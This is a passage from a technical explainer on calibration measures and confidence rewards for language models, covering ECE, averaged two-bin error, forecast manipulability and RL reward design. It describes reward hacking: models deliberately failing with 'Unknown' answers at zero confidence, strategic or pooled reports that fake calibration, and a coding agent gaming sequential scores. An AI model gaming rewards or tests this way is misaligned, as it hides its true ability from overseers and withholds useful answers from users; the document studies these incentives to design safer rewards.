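For each policy, the best $a$ makes this expression equal to the expected shortfall of harm, so minimising it favours policies whose worst cases are mild. The developer can compute $a$ without any report from the policy. The difficulty is measuring $Y$, because replacing it with a harm classifier's score would again reward policies for finding the classifier's mistakes.

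Conversely, a model can be dangerous even when the quantity it reports is elicitable and the loss rewards truthful reports perfectly. Elicitability concerns which report is best for a fixed distribution of outcomes. An agent that accurately forecasts great damage from its next action is truthful, and the loss does not discourage the action. If the agent can influence the outcome, it may even have a reason to make it predictable, because under squared loss a truthful agent's expected loss equals the outcome's variance. An agent that deletes a database every time and correctly forecasts how many records it will destroy has zero loss.

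## Calibration error as a measurement and as a reward

To find out whether a model that states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, a developer needs a batch of its reports, since a single outcome has no frequency. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $T$ claims in the batch into groups $B$ with equal or nearly equal stated probabilities. Let $\bar r_B$ be the average stated probability in a group and $\bar y_B$ the fraction of its claims that turn out true. Then

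$$\text{ECE}=\sum_B \frac{|B|}{T}\,\big|\bar r_B-\bar y_B\big|,$$

which is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

ECE is a useful diagnostic because it measures only miscalibration, in units that are easy to understand. The earlier model, which states 99% or 1% confidence where 90% or 10% would be right, has an ECE of 0.09 because its confidence is nine percentage points too extreme. You can't tell this from its Brier score of about 0.098, because a calibrated model could get the same score on slightly harder questions.

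A small ECE can be unreliable even when no model was trained on it. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that, in the worst case, the error in estimating calibration shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. By Wang's calculation, a much-cited ECE of 0.012 for an image classifier is below the measurement noise.

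### How pooling reports lowers the error

Suppose two independent claims have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 of being true, and a model reports exactly these numbers. Each claim forms its own group, so the observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1. The first claim has a gap of 0.4 if it is false, which has probability 0.6, and a gap of 0.6 if it is true, which has probability 0.4. Its expected gap is therefore 0.48. The second claim has the same expected gap, so reporting the true probabilities gives an expected ECE of 0.48.

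If the model reports 0.5 for both claims, they fall in the same group. With probability 0.52, exactly one of them is true and the ECE is zero. Otherwise, the ECE is 0.5. The expected ECE is therefore 0.24, half of what it would be if the model reported the true probabilities.

A larger sample can make the problem worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers true probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Truthful reports are almost surely all different, so every group still contains a single claim, and the ECE is at least one third, averaging about 0.48, however many claims there are. Always reporting 0.5 gives an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, to about 0.004 for 10,000 claims. Even a miscalibrated constant report of 0.51 gets about 0.01.

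Developers usually group reports into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. This helps, but *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a truthful reporter still spreads its claims over many bins, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 claims, ten bins and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, truthful reporting has an expected ECE of about 0.03, while always reporting 0.5 has one of about 0.01. Both errors approach zero as the sample grows, so with unlimited data binned ECE stops favouring the constant report, but it never favours truthful reporting.

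Hartline and colleagues prove that this trick works for any list of reports and every possible set of outcomes. Replacing each report with the list's average never raises ECE, binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance to calibration. Researchers designed the last two measures to be less sensitive to small changes in the reports. ECE cannot rise because gaps in opposite directions cancel when groups merge. A single group has an error of $|\bar r-\bar y|$, the size of the average signed gap, which cannot exceed the average size of the gaps.

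A policy can therefore achieve a low ECE without any new knowledge by stating its average confidence every time. Its users then cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether calibration measures reward truthful reports. Hartline and colleagues use three requirements. A measure is complete if its expected value tends to zero for every calibrated predictor as the sample grows. It is sound if its expected value does not tend to zero for any miscalibrated predictor. It is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected error on a finite sample.

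Binned ECE isn't truthful, but it is complete and sound if the number of bins grows slowly enough with the sample size, for example as its cube root. The Brier score is truthful but not complete. A forecaster who gives every fair coin toss a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated, yet scores 0.25 however many tosses there are. A forecaster who is certain of claims that are true only 75% of the time also scores 0.25. The Brier score gives both forecasters the right incentive, but it isn't enough on its own to identify which one is miscalibrated.

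The calibration part of the Brier score, without the refinement part, does not meet all three requirements, because pooling lowers it too. For the claims with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected calibration loss of 0.24, while reporting 0.5 for both gives 0.12.

### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that meets all three requirements, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). Draw a cutoff $q$ at random between 0 and 1 and split the claims into those with reports below $q$ and the rest. In each of the two bins, add up the differences between report and outcome and square the total. Then add the two squares, divide by $T^2$ and average over all cutoffs:

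$$\text{ATB}(r,y)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right].$$

The proof that ATB is truthful needs only the fact that variances of independent outcomes add up. Let $p_t$ be the true probability of claim $t$ and fix a cutoff. The total in a bin has the expected value $\sum(r_t-p_t)$ and the variance $\sum p_t(1-p_t)$, both summed over the claims in that bin. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Adding the two bins and averaging over cutoffs gives

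$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ATB}(r,y)\big]=\text{ATB}(r,p)+\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t),$$

where $\text{ATB}(r,p)$ is the same formula with true probabilities in place of outcomes. The last term doesn't depend on the reports. The first is never negative and is zero when every $r_t=p_t$, so no other reports can do better than the truth.

An ordinary binned error with squared gaps looks almost the same, but it divides the squared total in each bin by the number of claims there:

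$$\sum_B \frac{1}{T\,|B|}\Big(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2.$$

Because of this division, a reporter gains by moving all its claims into the same bin. Under truthful reporting, each occupied bin adds the average variance of its claims, divided by $T$, so ten occupied bins add roughly ten times as much error as one. Without the division, each claim adds its own variance whichever bin it is in, and moving claims gains nothing. The division is harmless if every bin has the same number of claims, so a developer can repair binned ECE by squaring the gaps and choosing bins of equal size.

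For the two claims with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, reporting the true probabilities and reporting 0.5 for both now tie at 0.12. Hartline and colleagues also prove that reporting the true probabilities is the single best rule when the claims are a random sample and the reporter must choose a rule before seeing which claims it gets. If each of two claims is equally likely to have a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, reporting the true probabilities averages 0.12 and always reporting 0.5 averages 0.125.

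All of this assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they may not be if several questions in a batch depend on the same fact. Suppose two claims are either both true or both false, with equal probability. Reporting 0.5 for both gives an ATB of 0.25, because the two errors always have the same sign and add up. Reporting 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other gives about 0.226, because the cutoff sometimes separates the claims. The Brier score is computed for each claim separately, so correlation between claims does not make it reward false reports.

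### Information that calibration measures barely reward

The table adds ECE and ATB to the Brier scores of the three hypothetical models used earlier to illustrate calibration and refinement. Each model gets 70% of its answers right, and the third differs from the second only in that its confidence is exaggerated. The ECE values exclude sampling noise.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Expected ATB on 1,000 questions |
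|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.00021 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.0051 |

ATB detects the exaggeration very well. Its expected value for a calibrated model is at most $1/(4T)$, here 0.00025, and the overconfident model's value is about twenty times that. As a training objective, though, it rewards a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones more than a model that can but is somewhat overconfident. The Brier score ranks the two models the other way, as most users probably would.

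Of the two calibrated models, the informative one has the lower expected ATB. Lu and colleagues prove that, under any truthful measure, if one calibrated predictor's reports amount to another's with noise added, the noisier predictor never has the lower expected error. But the reward for information is tiny. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated predictor's expected ATB equals its Brier score divided by $T$, so the difference between the two calibrated models is 0.12 under the Brier score and 0.00012 under ATB with 1,000 questions. Any complete measure must have this weakness, because it has to approach zero for every calibrated predictor, informed or not.

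ATB can also penalize a policy for improving in small steps. Hartline and colleagues describe a sequence of outcomes that alternates between 0 and 1. A constant report of 0.5 is calibrated, and so is a perfect forecast, but reports of 0.25 and 0.75, halfway between the two, are badly miscalibrated. ATB is 0 for the constant report, about 0.016 at the halfway point and 0 again for the perfect forecast, while the Brier score falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.06 to 0. If a policy starts at 0.5 and begins to learn which claims are true, ATB would at first penalize it for moving its reports gradually in the right direction. Truthfulness guarantees that reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected error, but it does not guarantee that training will reach those reports.

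These weaknesses matter much less if the developer trains on the Brier score and uses ATB to check calibration. Both numbers come from actual outcomes, so ATB remains informative after such training, as long as the check uses new and roughly independent questions.

### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can report a list of probabilities, one for each answer. Lu and colleagues extend the proof above to these lists. They compute a squared binned error for each answer's probabilities, without dividing by bin size, and average over the answers. The resulting measure is truthful for any method of choosing bins that doesn't use the outcomes.

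Developers often score only the model's confidence in its top answer. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting score is not truthful, even if the measure applied to the confidences is. Suppose that on each of $n$ questions with ten options, the true probabilities are 50% for one option, 40% for a second and 10% for a third. A truthful model names the first option with 50% confidence and has an expected error of $0.5\times0.5/n=0.25/n$. A model that gives all ten options 10% leaves the choice of top answer to a tie-breaking rule. If the rule picks the third option, the confidence of 10% is correct and the expected error is only $0.1\times0.9/n=0.09/n$.

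The model has changed which claim the measure scores, and an answer that is nearly always wrong has a more predictable outcome than one that is right half the time. Adding the fraction of wrong answers, divided by $n$, to the measure fixes this. The truthful model's expected error becomes $0.75/n$ and the other model's $0.99/n$. Since the added term is never more than $1/n$, it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, and the measure stays complete and sound. For a calibrated model, the expected corrected error is $1/n$ times the expected value of a familiar score, which adds one point for a wrong answer to the Brier score of the stated confidence.

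Lu and colleagues tested these measures on image classifiers with a hundred classes. They trained one small network on 40 training sets of different sizes, saved versions of it throughout training, and adjusted each version's confidence with a single scaling factor fitted on separate data. They checked whether versions with fewer classification errors also had lower calibration error. For the usual ECE of the top confidence, the rank correlation was 0.97 with 2,000 bins, about zero with 20 bins and −0.28 with 5 bins. A developer could therefore reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration by changing the number of bins.

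The truthful error averaged over classes had correlations of 0.99, 0.89 and 0.88 for the same numbers of bins. The correlation for the corrected top-confidence error fell from 0.998 to 0.69 and then 0.27, so truthfulness alone didn't make the rankings stable. Agreement with accuracy is only a partial test of a calibration measure, because an accurate model can be overconfident. Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking guarantees require nearly calibrated predictors and may fail for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

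### Reports made one after another

So far the reporter has had to give all its reports before seeing any outcomes. But a coding agent might forecast whether each change will pass its tests and see the result before making the next forecast. It can then use later forecasts to offset the calibration error from earlier ones.

Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with events in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen and an event that certainly will. The truthful reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the tosses will rarely split exactly 50–50, and this sampling error gives the truthful forecaster an expected ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the toss, but then reports 0.5 for one of the certain events too. If the toss comes up 1, it chooses the event that won't happen, and if the toss comes up 0, it chooses the event that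 will. Each block then adds one 0 and one 1 to the group of events given 0.5, so the ECE is exactly zero. The Brier score penalizes this strategy, because the false reports about certain events double the expected score from 0.083 to 0.167.

The example uses events that are certain to keep it simple, but the strategy also works without them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any sequence of $T$ independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like $\sqrt T$, while some other forecaster keeps it to a power of $\log T$.

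One remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events, where each event has an even chance of being included, and average over all subsets. The forecaster cannot cancel an earlier error with a later report because the later event may be in the subset when the earlier one isn't. Under this measure, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any forecaster can achieve.

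Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that if a measure for sequential forecasts is complete and sound, then on long enough sequences some false reporting strategy has a lower expected error than truthful reporting, even when the events are independent. As an example, take a measure that ignores the order of events, and let the first $n$ events be fair coin tosses and the next $n$ be certain to happen. With probability $2^{-n}$, every toss comes up 0. The truthful forecaster then has $n$ reports of 0.5, all followed by 0, and $n$ reports of 1, all followed by 1, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events has equal numbers of 0s and 1s at 0.5, which looks perfectly calibrated. When $n$ is large enough, a complete and sound measure must give the second record the lower error.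 A forecaster who reports falsely only when every toss comes up 0 therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always truthful.

Such luck is so rare that the gain can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues start from the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling error and treat anything below zero as zero. They then add the Brier score with a small weight that shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected error under this measure to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. This relative guarantee depends on the Brier score, which penalizes every forecaster for the unavoidable uncertainty in the outcomes. Calibration error within the allowance adds nothing to the measure, whether or not the forecaster's reports are truthful.

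### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also appear calibrated. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee that ECE approaches zero over a long sequence of events, whatever the outcomes, even if an adversary who has seen every earlier forecast chooses them. Haghtalab and colleagues report that the average error of Foster and Vohra's method shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of events.

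The forecaster has to randomise. If an adversary knew each forecast in advance, it could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The guarantee holds only if the adversary chooses the weather without seeing the random draw.

A simple version of the method uses only multiples of 10%. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, which is positive if rain has come more often than forecast. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive, so there must be two neighbouring values where the lower one's total is at least zero and the higher one's is at most zero.

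Suppose the total is +3 for 40% and −1 for 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Now consider the expected change in the sum of the squared totals. If it rains, the main part of the change is

$$2\left[\tfrac14\cdot 3\cdot 0.6+\tfrac34\cdot(-1)\cdot 0.5\right]=0.15,$$

and if it stays dry, it is

$$2\left[\tfrac14\cdot 3\cdot(-0.4)+\tfrac34\cdot(-1)\cdot(-0.5)\right]=0.15.$$

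This part of the change does not depend on the weather, and a finer scale makes it smaller. The rest of the change is never more than 1. The squared totals therefore grow slowly enough that, with a suitably fine scale, the average gap between forecast and frequency tends to zero. The forecaster needs to know only the record so far, and nothing else about the weather. *Calibeating*, a later paper on forecasting, notes that Foster and Vohra's result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

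Other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if someone can randomise their forecasts so that the test is unlikely to reject them, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Sandroni had shown in 2003 that tests in a wide class are manipulable if a true expert can reliably pass them. The game-theoretic argument for this treats the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make the forecaster fail. If nature first commits to a random process and the forecaster knows it, the forecaster can report the true probabilities and pass, say, 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who commits first when both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that passes about 95% of the time whatever nature does, and using it requires no knowledge of the process.

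Some tests on infinite sequences don't meet the technical conditions of the minimax theorem. In 2008 Shmaya removed nearly all of the remaining restrictions by proving that a Borel test is manipulable whenever it examines a single forecaster's predictions as events unfold and a true expert passes it whatever the process is. Borel tests include practically any rule an examiner could write down.

Each condition suggests a way out, and *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the research on these approaches. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that true experts pass and that nobody can manipulate, so it must lie outside the class that Shmaya's theorem covers. An examiner can, for instance, demand a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for histories that never occur. The strategy needed to manipulate a test may also be impossible to carry out. In *Expressible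 inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) study tests that a computer can run and find one that resists manipulation. Since any such test is also a Borel test, some strategy does beat it, but no computer can execute that strategy.

The most practical solution is to compare forecasters. A cross-calibration test groups events by the combination of forecasts that two or more forecasters gave. On days when one says 90% and another says 50%, the frequency of rain cannot match both. An ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated when events are grouped only by its own forecasts, but it cannot be sure of doing so when they are also grouped by an informed rival's. The test works only if at least one rival is informed and the ignorant forecaster cannot copy that rival's forecasts.

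The Brier score also compares stated probabilities with outcomes, but it scores each forecast individually instead of grouping them. It includes refinement loss, which is high when forecasts do little to separate events that happen from events that don't. An uninformed forecaster can pass calibration tests and still have a high refinement loss, so an equally calibrated but better-informed forecaster gets a better score.

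## Rewarding a language model for accurate confidence

A language model writes both an answer and its confidence in that answer, so it can get a better confidence score by changing the answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. The Brier score still works as a training reward for stated confidence, as long as the developer combines it with a large enough reward for correct answers.

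### Why models guess

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers usually train them with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward even when $p$ is 0.01. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in this training keeps it accurate.

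Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues proposed a penalty for wrong answers. As Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the scheme, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. The expected reward for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

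which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs nine.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) write in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention, which reinforces overconfidence. Their benchmark of factual questions, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs, uses threshold scoring with $t=0.5$, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

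The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best net score, answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and have a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

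These rates count every wrong answer as a guess, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions, and that confidence is accurate. Under this benchmark's scoring, it should answer all of them. It would get 80 right and 20 wrong, for a good net score of 60 but a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. A developer has to ask a model for its confidence to find out whether it can predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

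### Correctness minus squared error

Threshold scoring shows only whether a model's confidence is above one threshold, while different users need different thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore trained models to state a probability $q$ along with each answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2 .$$

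The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as in the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. Subtracting it from the expected value of $z$, which is $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If a model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, stating honest confidence gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty in the second answer would lower its expected reward to −0.40. Apart from its sign and a constant, the reward is the score that Frongillo and Kash's construction gives for an answer reported together with its chance of being wrong.

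The reward $R$ is also the average score under threshold scoring when the threshold $t$ is random. The threshold has density $2(1-t)$, which makes low thresholds more common, and the model counts as answering whenever $q$ is above $t$. A correct answer then earns on average $\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2$, which are the two values of $R$.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, without a KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so many could not be answered with certainty. The other runs used 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each model on similar questions and on several other kinds of datasets.

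| Training data and reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, HotpotQA tests) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (original model, mathematics tests) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
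| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness minus squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After training on correctness alone, the HotpotQA model had a Brier score of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 37% of them wrong would have exactly these scores. The combined reward lowered the Brier score to 0.21. Always stating 62% confidence would have lowered it to about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.69 also indicates a real but limited ability to tell them apart.

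The model trained with the combined reward was also instructed to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which might explain part of the result. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the correctness-only model, which lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the combined-reward model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Training a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers are correct worked nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On mathematics, this second model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the combined-reward model did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

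Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in *RL-ARC*, a later replication that trained three models on mathematics with the same reward. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6% to 66.0% for the newer Qwen3-8B. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 59.5% to 52.1%, while ECE improved only from 0.35 to 0.29. On other kinds of questions, ECE improved a great deal for all three models but remained between 0.20 and 0.28.

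Lee and Lee propose asking the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. Their reward subtracts the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the reasoning confidence when it is wrong. This gave lower calibration errors and lost less accuracy on mathematics, but the new reward is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state in it is $p/(1+p(1-p))$, which is 0.4 when $p$ is 0.5. Pushing an overconfident model towards understatement can improve its measured calibration, but a model that maximised this reward would be underconfident.

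### Deliberately wrong answers

A model rewarded only on its Brier score can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as "Unknown" or a string of nonsense, with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive only if that reward is large enough compared with the confidence penalty.

Suppose a developer uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The reward is then $1+\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right, and which honestly states 10%, can expect

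$$0.1+0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9\approx-0.225 .$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.1% earns −0.001, so the model does better by not trying unless its chance of being right is at least about 65%. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, whether or not it tries. Any false report is therefore in the answer rather than the stated confidence.

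The Brier score can cause the same problem if its weight is too high. With weight $k$ on the squared error, an honest model expects

$$p-k\,p(1-p)=p\,(1-k+kp).$$

For $k$ up to 1, the expected reward from trying is never negative and rises steadily with $p$. For larger $k$, it is negative whenever $p$ is below $(k-1)/k$. With $k=2$, a model with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.125 if it tries and 0 if it deliberately fails. Trying has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

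Even at $k=1$, the expected reward for attempting a hard question is small. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025, compared with 0.05 when only correctness counts. Lowering $k$ to 0.5 raises the expected reward to about 0.026 and keeps honest confidence optimal, but halves the penalty for misstating confidence.

### When a combined reward is safe

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions. First, $f(c)$ must increase with $c$, and $g(c)$ must decrease. Second, the model must get the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of being correct. Third, an honest model's expected reward must rise with that probability, so that it always gains by answering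 as well as it can. A weak version of the conditions allows ties.

Their theorem, for smooth $f$ and $g$, is that the weak conditions hold exactly when there is a function $v(c)\ge 0$ with

$$f'(c)=(1-c)\,v(c),\qquad g'(c)=-c\,v(c),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0),$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ stand for the limits as confidence approaches zero. If $v$ is positive everywhere, the strict conditions hold too.

The first condition can be read off from the signs of the two slopes. For the second, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p f(c)+(1-p)g(c)$, and the slope of this in $c$ is

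$$p(1-c)v(c)-(1-p)c\,v(c)=(p-c)\,v(c).$$

The slope of the expected reward in $c$ is positive while $c$ is below $p$ and negative above, so the model does best by reporting $c=p$. For the third condition, let $G(p)=pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$ be the expected reward of an honest model. Its slope is $f(p)-g(p)$, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. This gap never shrinks as $p$ rises, because its slope is $v$, which is never negative. The third condition therefore holds as long as the gap is non-negative at $p=0$.

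A convex curve $G$ underlies every proper score. For the reward to be safe when the model also chooses its answers, $G$ must never decrease. With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers at zero confidence is $1-k$, so the limit on $k$ is exactly 1. For correctness plus the logarithmic score, this gap is minus infinity. Damani and colleagues had already proved that a bounded proper score is safe if the reward for correctness is large enough. The new theorem also covers correctness rewards that vary with confidence.

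The logarithmic score can still work if the developer limits the confidence a model may state. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, the gap is non-negative for every confidence above 1/203. Restricting confidence to the range from 1/203 to 202/203 therefore removes the model's incentive to fail deliberately. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting the weak conditions is a weighted average of threshold scores, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

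### Which rewards models exploited

The theorem describes incentives, which a model may or may not learn to exploit during training. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on four datasets and compared its accuracy under different rewards. The table shows some of the results, including those for the hard questions from two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and for the easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

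| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

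On every dataset, the model stopped answering correctly when its reward was a confidence score alone, whether Brier or logarithmic. On the modified HotpotQA, the reward with twice the squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, in which failing on purpose earns more reward only when success is unlikely. With the logarithmic score, failing on purpose earns more reward up to a higher chance of success, and this score reduced accuracy more. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

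On DeepMath, both of these rewards destroyed accuracy at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, doubling the squared error had almost no effect, even on hard questions that the model usually gets wrong. The model had an incentive to fail those questions, but it did not learn to do so in training. On the original HotpotQA, where accuracy was about 66%, neither reward reduced it by more than about one percentage point. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will exploit such a reward, so one training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

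The safe rewards mostly kept accuracy close to its level under correctness-only training. One exception was a reward of $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which comes from averaging threshold scores with equal weight on every threshold. It meets the strict conditions, but on DeepMath it cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, possibly because it gives little reward for answers that are unlikely to be right, even when the stated confidence is accurate. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, stated with 40% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.09 under this rule, compared with 0.16 under correctness minus squared error.

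### Choosing between overconfidence and underconfidence

Two safe rewards can penalise the same mistake very differently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under correctness minus squared error, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the equal-weight reward, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Both rewards are highest at 70%, so the difference would not affect a model that always found the best report. But trained models make errors, and they will tend to make more of the errors that lose less reward.

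Tan and colleagues ranked their safe rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence. Correctness alone doesn't penalise it at all, correctness minus squared error penalises it more, and the equal-weight reward penalises it most. They then measured the gap between accuracy and average confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. Models were generally more overconfident when trained on rewards that penalised overconfidence less. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses counted as wrong because their format was invalid.

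On BigMath, the correctness-minus-squared-error reward and the equal-weight reward both produced well-calibrated models, even though the second penalises overconfidence more. So a developer could choose a reward that penalises the more harmful error more heavily, at least where training leaves some error. Strict propriety doesn't determine which reward to choose, and the DeepMath result is a reason to check accuracy after choosing one.

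### Several answers at once

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis needs a list of possibilities and a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences, so each squared error has a weight of one third, well within the safe limit.

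On DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be correct for one patient, this training produced well-calibrated confidence, both for the first answer on the list and for the list as a whole. The ECE for the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 when the reward only counted correct answers. The stated chance that at least one answer on the list was correct was off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.13. However, the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer and a confidence.

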